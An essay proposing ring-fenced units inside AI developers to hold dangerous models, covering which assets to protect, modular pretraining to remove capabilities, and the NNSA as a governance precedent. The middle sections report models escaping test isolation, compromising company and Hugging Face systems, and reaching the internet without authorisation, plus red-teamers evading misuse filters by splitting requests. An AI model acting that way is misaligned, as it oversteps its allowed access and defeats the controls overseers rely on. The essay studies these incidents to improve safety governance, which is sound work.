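# Ring-fenced units for controlling dangerous AI capabilities inside a developer

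## What a ring-fenced unit is

A ring-fenced unit is a part of an organisation that does one sensitive job under its own charter, with a protected budget and its own security rules. The larger organisation, its parent, still owns it. Ring-fencing money means setting it aside so that its owner cannot spend it on anything else. To create a ring-fenced unit, the parent sets aside people and authority as well as money, and accepts limits on taking them back. For example, the US Department of Energy contains a semi-autonomous agency that works on nuclear weapons. At a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), such a unit would hold the models and findings that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. It might also judge which models the company can safely use or sell.

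Ring-fenced units are a proposal for AI, and no frontier developer has publicly described one with all the features below. OpenAI moved the other way in July 2026, when it merged safety with research under one vice president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026).

### Five features

A unit is ring-fenced when it has a charter, a protected budget, a security perimeter, and a reporting line that bypasses the managers it constrains, and its parent still owns it.

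The charter is the document, or in a government the law, that sets the unit's task, its powers, whom it answers to and how far anyone may interfere with it. It matters most when someone senior wants an exception. A protected budget is a minimum of money, staff or computing power that the parent cannot take back during a set period. A unit authorized to test models has very little power if it has no computers to run the tests. The security perimeter is the set of technical and personnel controls over who and what can enter or leave. The reporting line has to run to someone other than the executives whose projects the unit can delay, such as a committee of the board, because a safety chief whose pay and promotion depend on the head of product has a constant incentive to find the product safe.

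Ownership ties the unit to the company, while the other features in this list shield the unit from it. It belongs in the list because it explains both what the unit can do and where it is weak. As part of the company, the unit can have the models on its own machines from the start of training, which no outsider can count on. But the company can also sack the unit's staff, and it can usually rewrite a charter it wrote. A ring fence can at most make such interference slow and visible.

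### Neighbouring forms

Most of these features turn up separately in more familiar arrangements.

| Form | Charter | Protected budget | Security perimeter | Reporting line past the managers it constrains | Parent owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary department | Sometimes, but executives can change it | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Ring-fenced unit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
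| Legally separate subsidiary | Yes, as a company | Only if the parent binds itself | Only if the parent binds itself | Only if its directors are independent | Yes |
| Outside regulator | Yes, in law | Not the developer's to cut | Around its own files, not the developer's models | Yes | No |

An embedded team consists of safety staff who work inside the research or product groups they check. This lets them see problems early, but the group's manager sets their tasks and writes their performance reviews.

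An ordinary department has a head, an annual budget and perhaps a locked floor, but the executives above it can take any of these away. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group shows how much oversight a developer can build without a ring fence. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, this group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards that a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees that decision, but the executives who make it also have a business to run.

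A ring-fenced unit can be a subsidiary, but many subsidiaries are not ring-fenced. Although a subsidiary is a separate legal company with its own accounts and directors, this does not necessarily make it independent. The parent holds the shares, so unless it has bound itself, it can replace the directors, take out the money and give its own staff access.

An outside regulator has a statutory charter and does not answer to the developer. But it does not own the models, so they stay on the developer's machines, and the regulator sees only what the law entitles it to see.

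In November 2026 OpenAI added a hybrid that fits none of these rows, making staff from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) "embedded assessors". Depending on the assessment, they get access to source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Working for another employer gives their judgement some protection, but OpenAI still decides what they can access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside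 the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Apollo Research, also proposes that each developer create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise the company's use of its own most advanced systems, with tiers of access according to need. This arrangement would do much of what a charter and a perimeter would do. Whether the two bodies could resist a determined executive would depend on who funded them and whom they reported to.

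### What the fence would go round

A model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model does its work well. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Suppose an invented developer has 3,000 staff, a ring-fenced unit of 60 and a new model with one trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights fill one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. One employee with the right permissions could copy the whole model and carry it out of the building. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risk, lists encryption, constant monitoring and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased weights.

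Safeguards are measures that stop a model from doing harm it is capable of. Some are in the model's weights, because developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate from the model, such as filters on questions and answers. An unsafeguarded version lacks the refusal training or the filters. Developers keep such versions for research. Stix and colleagues describe a common one, the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones, and which companies do not offer to the public.

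One reason to have unsafeguarded versions of a model is to test for dangerous capabilities. Testers try to establish whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, or could itself escape human control. If a model refuses to answer, testers can't tell what it is capable of, so they need the unsafeguarded version, which is the one the company would least like to lose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that developers' policies share an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities so that the tests do not underestimate it.

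Someone also has to interpret the test results. OpenAI sorts models into tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 2 model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known threat, and a tier 3 model could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A low score on some tests can help to rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, because the tests measure stand-ins for the real task. OpenAI also treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. It ultimately decides the tier through "a holistic judgment", made on incomplete evidence and quite possibly with a launch date depending on it.

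Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including ones it has not released. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it to the public. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of an OpenAI post, OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

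Stix and colleagues (2025) suspected that safeguards would be weaker inside a company than outside it, though they said this was speculation. They reasoned that safeguards often make a model less capable, and that the fear of losing customers, which pushes developers to make public products safe, matters less for internal use. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, later reported the view of two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that companies had many times not put internal safeguards in place.

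By their own accounts, the companies have been extending their rules on internal use. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described wider controls, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and monitoring of every internal deployment in which the model can use tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review process before internal deployment.

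### Why keeping a model inside is not enough

The question of who should hold such models became pressing in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, so it is good evidence that the alarm exists but weaker evidence of how widely staff share it. People in and around both companies were arguing over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

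An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

Events in the preceding months support Anthropic's point. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models with reduced safeguards, to see everything they could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, along with the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and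 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In September a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network settings and got limited internet access, and IT之家 reported that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

All of this happened during testing or training, and a ring-fenced unit would presumably take over testing. Controls on people alone would have done little to stop it. A unit might have reduced the number of places where a company runs models with weakened safeguards, and might have required approval from someone with no stake in the schedule before a test began. This is a guess, since nobody has tried it.

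The proposal to keep the strongest models in house also makes a developer's internal rules more important. Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that companies would use some systems only internally, perhaps for their whole working life. For a model like that, those rules would be most of the protection anyone has.

### Two aims that can conflict

A ring-fenced unit can serve two aims. One is custody, which means keeping weights, unsafeguarded versions and test findings away from most of the company, so that a thief or a careless employee can reach less. The other is independent judgement, which means keeping commercial pressure off the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous. The break-ins of 2026 were failures of custody in which the model itself got out. The fear about profits that staff described to Axios concerns judgement, as does an allegation California made when it sued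 OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro quoted the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", though this is a plaintiff's description.

Custody and judgement conflict because custody works best when few people have the information, while judgement improves when more people can question it. Suppose that the 60 people in the invented unit conclude that the trillion-parameter model is safe enough to sell. The other 2,940 cannot repeat the tests, which need a version that only the unit may run, so they cannot tell sound work from an honest mistake or a quiet favour to the chief executive. If the unit instead finds the model too dangerous, the people who built it have to accept a ruling based on evidence they are not allowed to read, and they will want a second opinion from somebody with permission to give one.

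Von Arx raised a version of the same problem when she objected to the limits on OpenAI's assessors. She told Boise State Public Radio that ordinary employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor loses some of that help with every restriction on whom they may talk to, whether the restriction is for security or to avoid embarrassment.

Custody can also bias a unit's judgement, because people who research a model acquire an interest in keeping it running, and a unit that alone holds the company's most capable system will have plenty of interesting research to do. A charter can rank custody and research in order of priority, or assign them to separate groups with separate heads. But a unit of 60 has few people to split between groups once some of them are watching the machines around the clock.

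## Which parts of a model the unit would hold

A unit of 60 people cannot guard everything that a company of 3,000 makes, and trying would halt much of the company's work, so the developer has to choose what the unit holds. The candidates are the full weights, versions without safeguards, versions fine-tuned to show the worst a model can do, test questions and answers, the settings of misuse filters, training methods, and discoveries about how a model works inside. If leaked, some of these would let a stranger do great harm, while others would mostly help a competitor. Some leaks are also easier to undo than others, since a company can cancel a leaked password but not a copied file.

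### The candidates

A thief would gain most from the full weights. A stolen copy comes without the misuse filters. It still has the refusal training, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) classes that training with filters, as a method that restricts a model's outputs and leaves the underlying capability intact.

Most staff never need the weights, because they use the model through an interface that takes questions and returns answers. Once a model goes on sale, though, it has to run on many machines, and the engineers who maintain them need some access to the weights, so a unit could have sole custody only of an unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has such a model and does not plan to release it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor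 chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the company's own capability index, with wide error bars, and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. If someone stole it, Anthropic would know less than usual about what the stolen model could do. Training also leaves checkpoints behind, and a late one is nearly as good as the finished model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the steps taken to protect its GPT-6 Astra model.

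Unsafeguarded versions have several kinds of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, describes biology tests in which outside experts and the company's own science fellows worked with a helpful-only version. Anthropic also uses a helpful-only model as an automated attacker. Inside a sealed test environment, the attacker has 400 calls to get a protected model to perform tasks such as encrypting a victim's files. A unit would host this work, and many of the people doing it would come from outside the unit.

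The harm from a leak of an unsafeguarded version depends on whether the outsider gets a copy or only access. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which is a password that lets a program use a model. The Next Web reported that for roughly two weeks the key had also given access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without its biology filters. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, responding that quickly would not have helped. Even though they had only access, Anthropic could not take back anything they had learned.

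Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples. A developer that wants to know the most harm a model could do if misused can fine-tune a copy on dangerous material and test the result. Roland and colleagues did this with small models. They tried to remove the models' knowledge of a field, then fine-tuned them on about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from that field to see how much knowledge returned. The same test on a frontier model could produce the most dangerous file the developer has, because anyone who stole it would not need to do the fine-tuning themselves. Only a few testers need such a version, and they can delete it once they have their answer.

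Test questions and answers can cause harm in two ways. The first is that a leak can spoil the test, because if a later model trains on the questions, its score may reflect memory more than ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was worried about contamination, so it built a private version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

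The other harm is that the material helps an attacker, and this lasts longer in biology than in cyber. Anthropic's Firefox test uses flaws in version 147 of the browser that version 148 has fixed, so a leaked solution works only against people who have not updated. A correct answer about how to acquire or build a virus stays correct. Anthropic's biology set includes two long tasks on obtaining a pathogen from start to finish, and a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Few people need to read these. The staff who assemble training data have to keep the questions out of it, but the unit could run that check for them.

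The settings of misuse filters are much less sensitive. Anthropic's cyber filter for Fable 5.1 has two stages. A probe, a small detector, reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. A separate model then considers the probe's verdict and decides whether to block the conversation. Engineers need to adjust the filter often, because one that is too strict turns away honest customers, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless work. Someone who learned the settings would know better which requests get blocked, but outsiders can find out much of this by trial. Testers at Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, sent over 6,500 requests and sometimes got useful pieces of an attack by splitting it into innocent-looking questions. They got a working exploit only when a second, weaker model helped. The developer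 can also make leaked settings out of date by retraining the filter.

The unit could leave a filter's settings with the engineers but keep the right to grant exemptions from it. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biology filters from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 contractors who rated the company's models. It also switched off the logging of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later used another model to search the roughly 133 million exchanges these contractors generated, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company seems to have been lucky in who its contractors were.

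Training methods are the choices about data, design and procedure that turn computing power into a capable model. They would help a rival company or a government build a model of its own, though it would still need the chips. Because of this risk, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a safeguard that passes requests for help with frontier model development to a weaker Opus model. But researchers inside the company use this knowledge all day, and they still have it when they leave.

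Interpretability research looks for the patterns of internal activity behind a model's behavior. Researchers who find one can build a detector for it, like the probe in Anthropic's cyber filter. They can also change the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening the pattern while the model runs, using what is known as a steering vector. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic first planned to use steering vectors, among other methods, to make Fable 5 less helpful with frontier model development without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, after a hostile reaction. Someone could presumably use the same kind of finding to make a model behave worse. But a customer who can only send questions cannot alter the model's internal activity, so these findings are of little use to anyone without the weights. They also describe one particular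 model, and researchers would probably have to repeat the measurements on its successor.

### One model in several configurations

An inventory of files can miss the danger, because the same weights can be fairly safe or very dangerous depending on the systems around them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but when its filters flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The filters triggered consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic rates Fable's hacking ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. With the filters off, the same weights produced a full working attack in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so the figure overstates what an attacker could do to an ordinary user, but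 the filters still make a large difference to what people can do with the model.

Mythos 5.1, the configuration with looser safeguards, is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. At launch, applicants could apply through a life sciences programme, and a cyber programme was to follow. Anthropic also sells a third way to use the same weights, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. These customers get some of the benefit of Mythos but cannot ask it for whatever they like.

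Mythos still has its refusal training. On Anthropic's test of single, plainly harmful requests, it gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website. The helpful-only version is less restricted than Mythos, although even that version occasionally refuses.

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra along similar lines. It judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. But the full cyber capability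 initially went only to a small group of "alpha testers". An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name them. More defenders were to get access later under a tier called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes as general-purpose models with safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more than usual.

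A ring-fenced unit therefore could not keep the dangerous configuration to itself, because outside organisations are using it. The unit could hold the list of who gets which configuration, and the controls that enforce the list. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees selling cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so its sales staff have good reason to want a longer list.

Outside testers are a gap in any such arrangement. The three Claude break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened in an evaluation environment that a third party had misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all these cases the model was intentionally run without cyber safeguards.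 Ring-fencing the model inside the developer would not have helped unless the unit also set conditions for the outside testers it lent the model to.

### Confining a capability to a removable part

Ordinary training spreads knowledge across the network, so a unit can't lock up just the part that holds a dangerous skill and leave the rest to the company. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text. The training program then calculates the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which lets certain texts change only certain parameters. If all the virology texts adjust the same small set, the developer can later remove the model's knowledge of virology by setting those parameters to zero.

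The older solution is to leave the dangerous text out of training, but that requires finding it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but less than half of what it removed was hazardous. The paper's version of gradient routing sorts text into three groups. Text that is clearly from the target field updates only the parameters reserved for it. Some clearly harmless text trains the model with those parameters switched off, so that the model learns to work without them. Uncertain text updates the whole network. This does less damage than one would expect, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, uncertain text on the same subject mostly changes them too.

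They tried this on a model with 254 million parameters that learned from English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. To test how hard the biology was to restore, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost any. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. It also took 92 million tokens for a model trained on text strictly filtered to exclude biology and related subjects, so their method kept biology out about as well as strict filtering.

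Roland and colleagues went further and built a model with several removable parts, which they call modules. Each layer of the network has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject, and adds their outputs together:

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 combinations of skills. The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code).

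They measured the results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model that stopped after 60% of its training. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects a user is allowed to access and 0 for the rest. On a collection of children's stories, subjects with their module switched on averaged 0.95, and a subject with its module switched off scored 0.61. They then left half the training text unlabelled for the 800-million-parameter model. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, which removed none of the unlabelled text.

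A ratio of 0.6 is well above 0. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because most of what a small model learns from any text is general language, which it can pick up elsewhere. If they are right, removal should have a larger effect in larger models, and it did across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion the virology result with the module switched on was out of line with the other results. They also do not know how the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, would affect the separation.

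The unit could keep the module on its own machines while everyone else worked with a model that was poor at virology. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the total. The same share of the invented developer's trillion-parameter model would be 60 billion parameters, or 60 gigabytes at one byte each. The unit would also need a full copy of the core, because a module works only by adding to the core's output in every layer. The core and the modules train together, so whoever runs the training has both. The unit would therefore have to run the training itself, or remove the modules at the end and make sure that someone destroyed every checkpoint containing them.

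A thief who took only the core could also try to retrain it on virology. Shilov's team needed only 92 million tokens, compared with the 16 billion used to train the 800-million-parameter model, and Roland's team took their virology text from a public library of research papers. Withholding the module would delay the thief, perhaps for a long time if the dangerous knowledge is scarce. It would probably help less in cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one, and it is hard to see how a company could sell a model that programs very well but contains no knowledge of how programs break. For now a unit has to guard whole models, though that may change first for virology.

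### A rule for placing assets

The inventory suggests three tests for each asset: how severe a leak would be, how many people need the asset, and whether a safer substitute would serve them. Severity comes first because there is no reason to ring-fence something harmless. Judging severity should include whether the company can undo the leak. The number of people matters because everyone who enters the unit could lose or steal what is in it, and everyone who needs to enter but can't will work more slowly. A substitute can reduce the number who need to enter. For example, most people who want a frontier model are content with Fable and don't need Mythos.

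The proposed rule combines these tests. An asset belongs in the unit if a leak would do severe harm that the company could not undo, and if either few people need the asset or a safer substitute serves the others. The rule gives the following results for four assets at the invented developer.

| Asset | Harm if it leaks | Who needs it | Safer substitute | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version fine-tuned to show the worst case | Severe, no recall | A few testers, briefly | A written finding | Inside, until the testers delete it |
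| Virology test questions and answers | Serious, and the answers do not expire | The testers | Scores, and a check of training data by the unit | Inside |
| Weights of a model on sale | Severe, no recall | Engineers who run the service | The filtered model for most staff, none for these engineers | Split |
| Training methods | Serious, but the holder still needs chips and time | Hundreds of researchers | None | Outside |

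Training methods stay outside the unit, even though a leak could do real harm. Putting them inside would mean either locking most researchers out of their own work or admitting most of the research department to the unit. The developer has to protect them with ordinary confidentiality instead. The unit can still hold a narrow part of this knowledge that few people need, such as the procedure for producing an unsafeguarded version of the model.

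The rule is hard to apply to the weights of a model on sale. A sensible split would give the unit the master copy and the power to approve every new copy, and leave the running copies with the engineers under strict access controls. This is weaker than sole custody, and a company that finds it too weak for a particular model can choose not to sell that model.

Two of the tests leave room for wishful thinking. Managers tend to overstate how many of their staff need something, so the unit should look at who has actually used it. Security staff can be too quick to decide that a substitute is good enough. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that cyber defenders using the standard models from several developers ran into so many refusals that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted users. The unit should ask the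 people who have to work with the substitute, and ask again as things change. For example, an attack on Firefox 147 can leave the unit once most people have updated their browsers, and a model that nobody outside the unit needed may become a product a month or two later.

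## Authority over and independence from the parent

Once a unit holds the dangerous versions of a model, other people in the company will ask for them. Suppose the head of sales at the invented developer asks the unit to give a large customer the new model without its misuse filters, and the unit refuses. The head of sales goes to the chief executive, who asks the head of the unit to reconsider. The outcome depends on whether the chief executive can order the unit to comply, or replace its head with someone who will. A charter has to settle this in advance, because once a dispute starts, each side will read an unclear rule in its own favour.

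### What a charter has to settle

The charter should specify who appoints the head of the unit and, more importantly, who can remove them. A chief executive who chooses the head will probably choose someone agreeable, and even a stubborn head will be careful if the chief executive can dismiss them immediately. A fixed term protects the head only if ending it early requires a stated reason or a second person's consent. It also gives the parent a regular chance to replace a poor head without a dispute.

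The charter also needs to name the people who may give orders to the unit's staff. A company's support departments can influence a unit without speaking to its head, so protecting the head is not enough. The finance department can delay a purchase order, and the general counsel can advise the unit's lawyer not to put a worrying test result in writing. If the general counsel also decides that lawyer's promotion, the advice will be hard to ignore.

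No part of a company can refuse every order, so the charter needs to list the orders that the unit may refuse. These might be orders to hand over weights, remove a safeguard or change a test result. The unit would have to obey all other orders, such as one to move to a cheaper building.

When the unit and its parent disagree about what the list covers, one person or committee has to decide by a deadline. The charter should also specify what happens before the decision, because if the launch goes ahead in the meantime, the unit will already have lost the dispute.

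These terms matter only if someone can enforce them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a good test case because Congress wrote similar terms into law and reviewers then examined the result for two decades.

### The law that created the NNSA

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after US nuclear weapons, works against nuclear proliferation and runs the naval reactors programme. It grew out of a spying scandal. In 1999 a House committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US thermonuclear weapons. President Clinton had the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, review the department's security. The board found that the weapons laboratories had a low regard for security and were at times hostile to it. It called the department a "dysfunctional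 bureaucracy" that could not reform itself.

Bill Richardson, the Secretary of Energy, tried to simplify the department's reporting lines in April 1999. A special panel of the House Armed Services Committee noted in the *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) that Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, afterwards reported to the department's Office of Science through an office in Oakland. The advisory board had proposed either an independent agency or a semi-autonomous one inside the department, with as little contact as possible between the agency and the department. Congress created the semi-autonomous agency in Title 32 of the defence act for fiscal 2000, which Clinton signed in October 1999.

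The most important provision limits who may direct the agency's staff. They answer to the NNSA Administrator, someone the Administrator has designated inside the agency, or the Secretary of Energy acting through the Administrator. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, they "shall not be responsible to, or subject to the authority, direction, or control of" anyone else in the department. A similar rule covers contractors, who do most of the agency's work. The Independent's *Nation’s nuclear weapon watchdog agency furloughs 1,400 workers* reported nearly 100,000 contractors and roughly 1,800 federal employees.

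An official elsewhere in the department who objects to something a weapons laboratory is doing cannot order it to stop. The official has to persuade the Secretary, who can instruct the Administrator, who instructs the laboratory. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can delegate this authority only to the Deputy Secretary, who cannot pass it on. The restrictions do not stop laboratory heads and contractors' employees from sending technical findings directly to the department, the President or Congress.

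The Secretary of Energy kept a good deal of power over the NNSA. The U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* allows the Administrator to set policies for the agency "unless disapproved by the Secretary of Energy". The Secretary also controlled the agency's budget and appointed its chiefs of security and counterintelligence. The NNSA is therefore independent of the Secretary's staff but not of the Secretary, whose orders it has no general right to refuse. It is only partly ring-fenced by the definition used for AI developers.

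### Officials with two posts

The department's leaders opposed the law and soon found they could weaken it by dual-hatting, which means giving one person a post in both the unit and the parent. When Clinton signed the act, he told Richardson to do the Administrator's job himself until further notice and to give department officials matching posts in the NNSA. Under the department's plan of January 2000, its directors of security and counterintelligence, its general counsel and its deputy general counsel would hold the same jobs at the NNSA, and the managers of the field offices would serve both organisations.

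The plan formally kept the law's chain of command but removed most of its effect. NNSA lawyers had to take orders from the NNSA's general counsel but not from the department's, and the plan gave both jobs to the same person. It also kept every NNSA lawyer under the department's professional supervision.

In February 2000 the House panel objected that the plan would violate the law and undermine the agency's semi-autonomy. It relied on the Congressional Research Service, which had found such appointments "plainly contrary to the letter and intent of the law". The department's defenders said a 1964 law allowed people to hold two offices. At a later House hearing, the panel put on record a memorandum in which the Research Service rejected that argument.

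The administration did have practical objections to the law. The Federalist Society's *Clinton to Nullify Provisions of National Security Law* reproduces the administration's complaint that the law set up contracting, personnel, public affairs and legal offices that the department already had. John Spratt, a Democrat on the House panel who refused to sign its report, asked whether Congress would pay for the extra staff. He thought the department's plan fell short of the law, but also that the law was unworkable.

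Spratt also questioned whether giving a stubborn organisation more independence would fix it. He pointed to the Atomic Energy Commission, an autonomous agency that had once run the weapons programme and had left pollution that the government was still paying to clean up. He asked how a Secretary who could not delegate authority could oversee the NNSA. Title 32 provided part of an answer. The Secretary could send department officials to review whatever NNSA work he chose and report back with recommendations, but those officials could not give orders. This division seems sensible for a company too, since the people who check a unit do not need to run it.

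In October 2000 Congress banned people, with a few exceptions, from holding posts in both the NNSA and the rest of the department. It also banned the use of public money to pay anyone who did. The pay ban makes the rule easier to enforce, because a payroll office can apply it without judging whose orders somebody is following. In the same month Congress barred the Secretary from reorganising the NNSA, except in ways listed elsewhere in the law. According to the U.S. Code, it also gave the first Administrator a three-year term and allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Later Administrators did not have that protection.

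Congress later reversed part of the separation. Since 2006, NNSA staff who work on intelligence and counterintelligence have answered to the Secretary or anyone the Secretary chooses. This restored the department's direct control over counterintelligence, even though spying was the reason for creating the agency. The arrangement was due to end in 2010, but Congress made it permanent.

### What the reviews found

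Despite the ban on dual posts, the department's offices still involved themselves in the NNSA's work. By 2013 Congress regarded the system as broken, and it set up a panel under Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. Augustine presented the panel's early findings at a hearing in March 2014, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015), and said that the experiment with a semi-autonomous agency "has failed" as implemented. The panel complained that the NNSA could no longer persuade its military customers that it would deliver weapons and buildings on time and within budget, though Mies assured the hearing that the weapons were safe and secure.

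The panel's final report appeared later in 2014, and the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) summarises its diagnosis. Congress had given the NNSA its own support offices, but the department had kept its old ones and still required major NNSA decisions to pass through them. An official running a site could therefore need agreement from two sets of people on the same question. Nobody was responsible for weighing the burden of a requirement against its benefit, and it was unclear whom to appeal to. Some support offices treated their own rules as a mission in themselves. This encouraged delay, because an office that holds up a project does not have to explain why it is late.

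Mies told the 2014 hearing that too many people could stop essential work, while those responsible for it often found their decisions ignored or overturned. He called the semi-autonomous model "fundamentally flawed". But he and Augustine said that the main problems were cultural, that many of them predated the NNSA, and that about 50 earlier studies had reached similar findings. Their testimony is therefore strong evidence that separation did not fix the department's problems, but weaker evidence of how many it caused, since the panel had no similar weapons agency without a ring fence for comparison.

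In 2012, three intruders broke into Y-12, a weapons production plant in Tennessee. Augustine, who helped to investigate, told the hearing that the intruders went to jail, the contractor lost its job, and some of the contractor's employees lost theirs. As far as he could discover, the government officials involved either moved sideways or faced no action. Congress had wanted a clear chain of command partly so that somebody would answer for failures like this one, but the new reporting lines did not achieve that. Augustine blamed civil service rules that make it hard to remove people. Removing people would be easier in a private company, but someone there would still have to be willing to do it.

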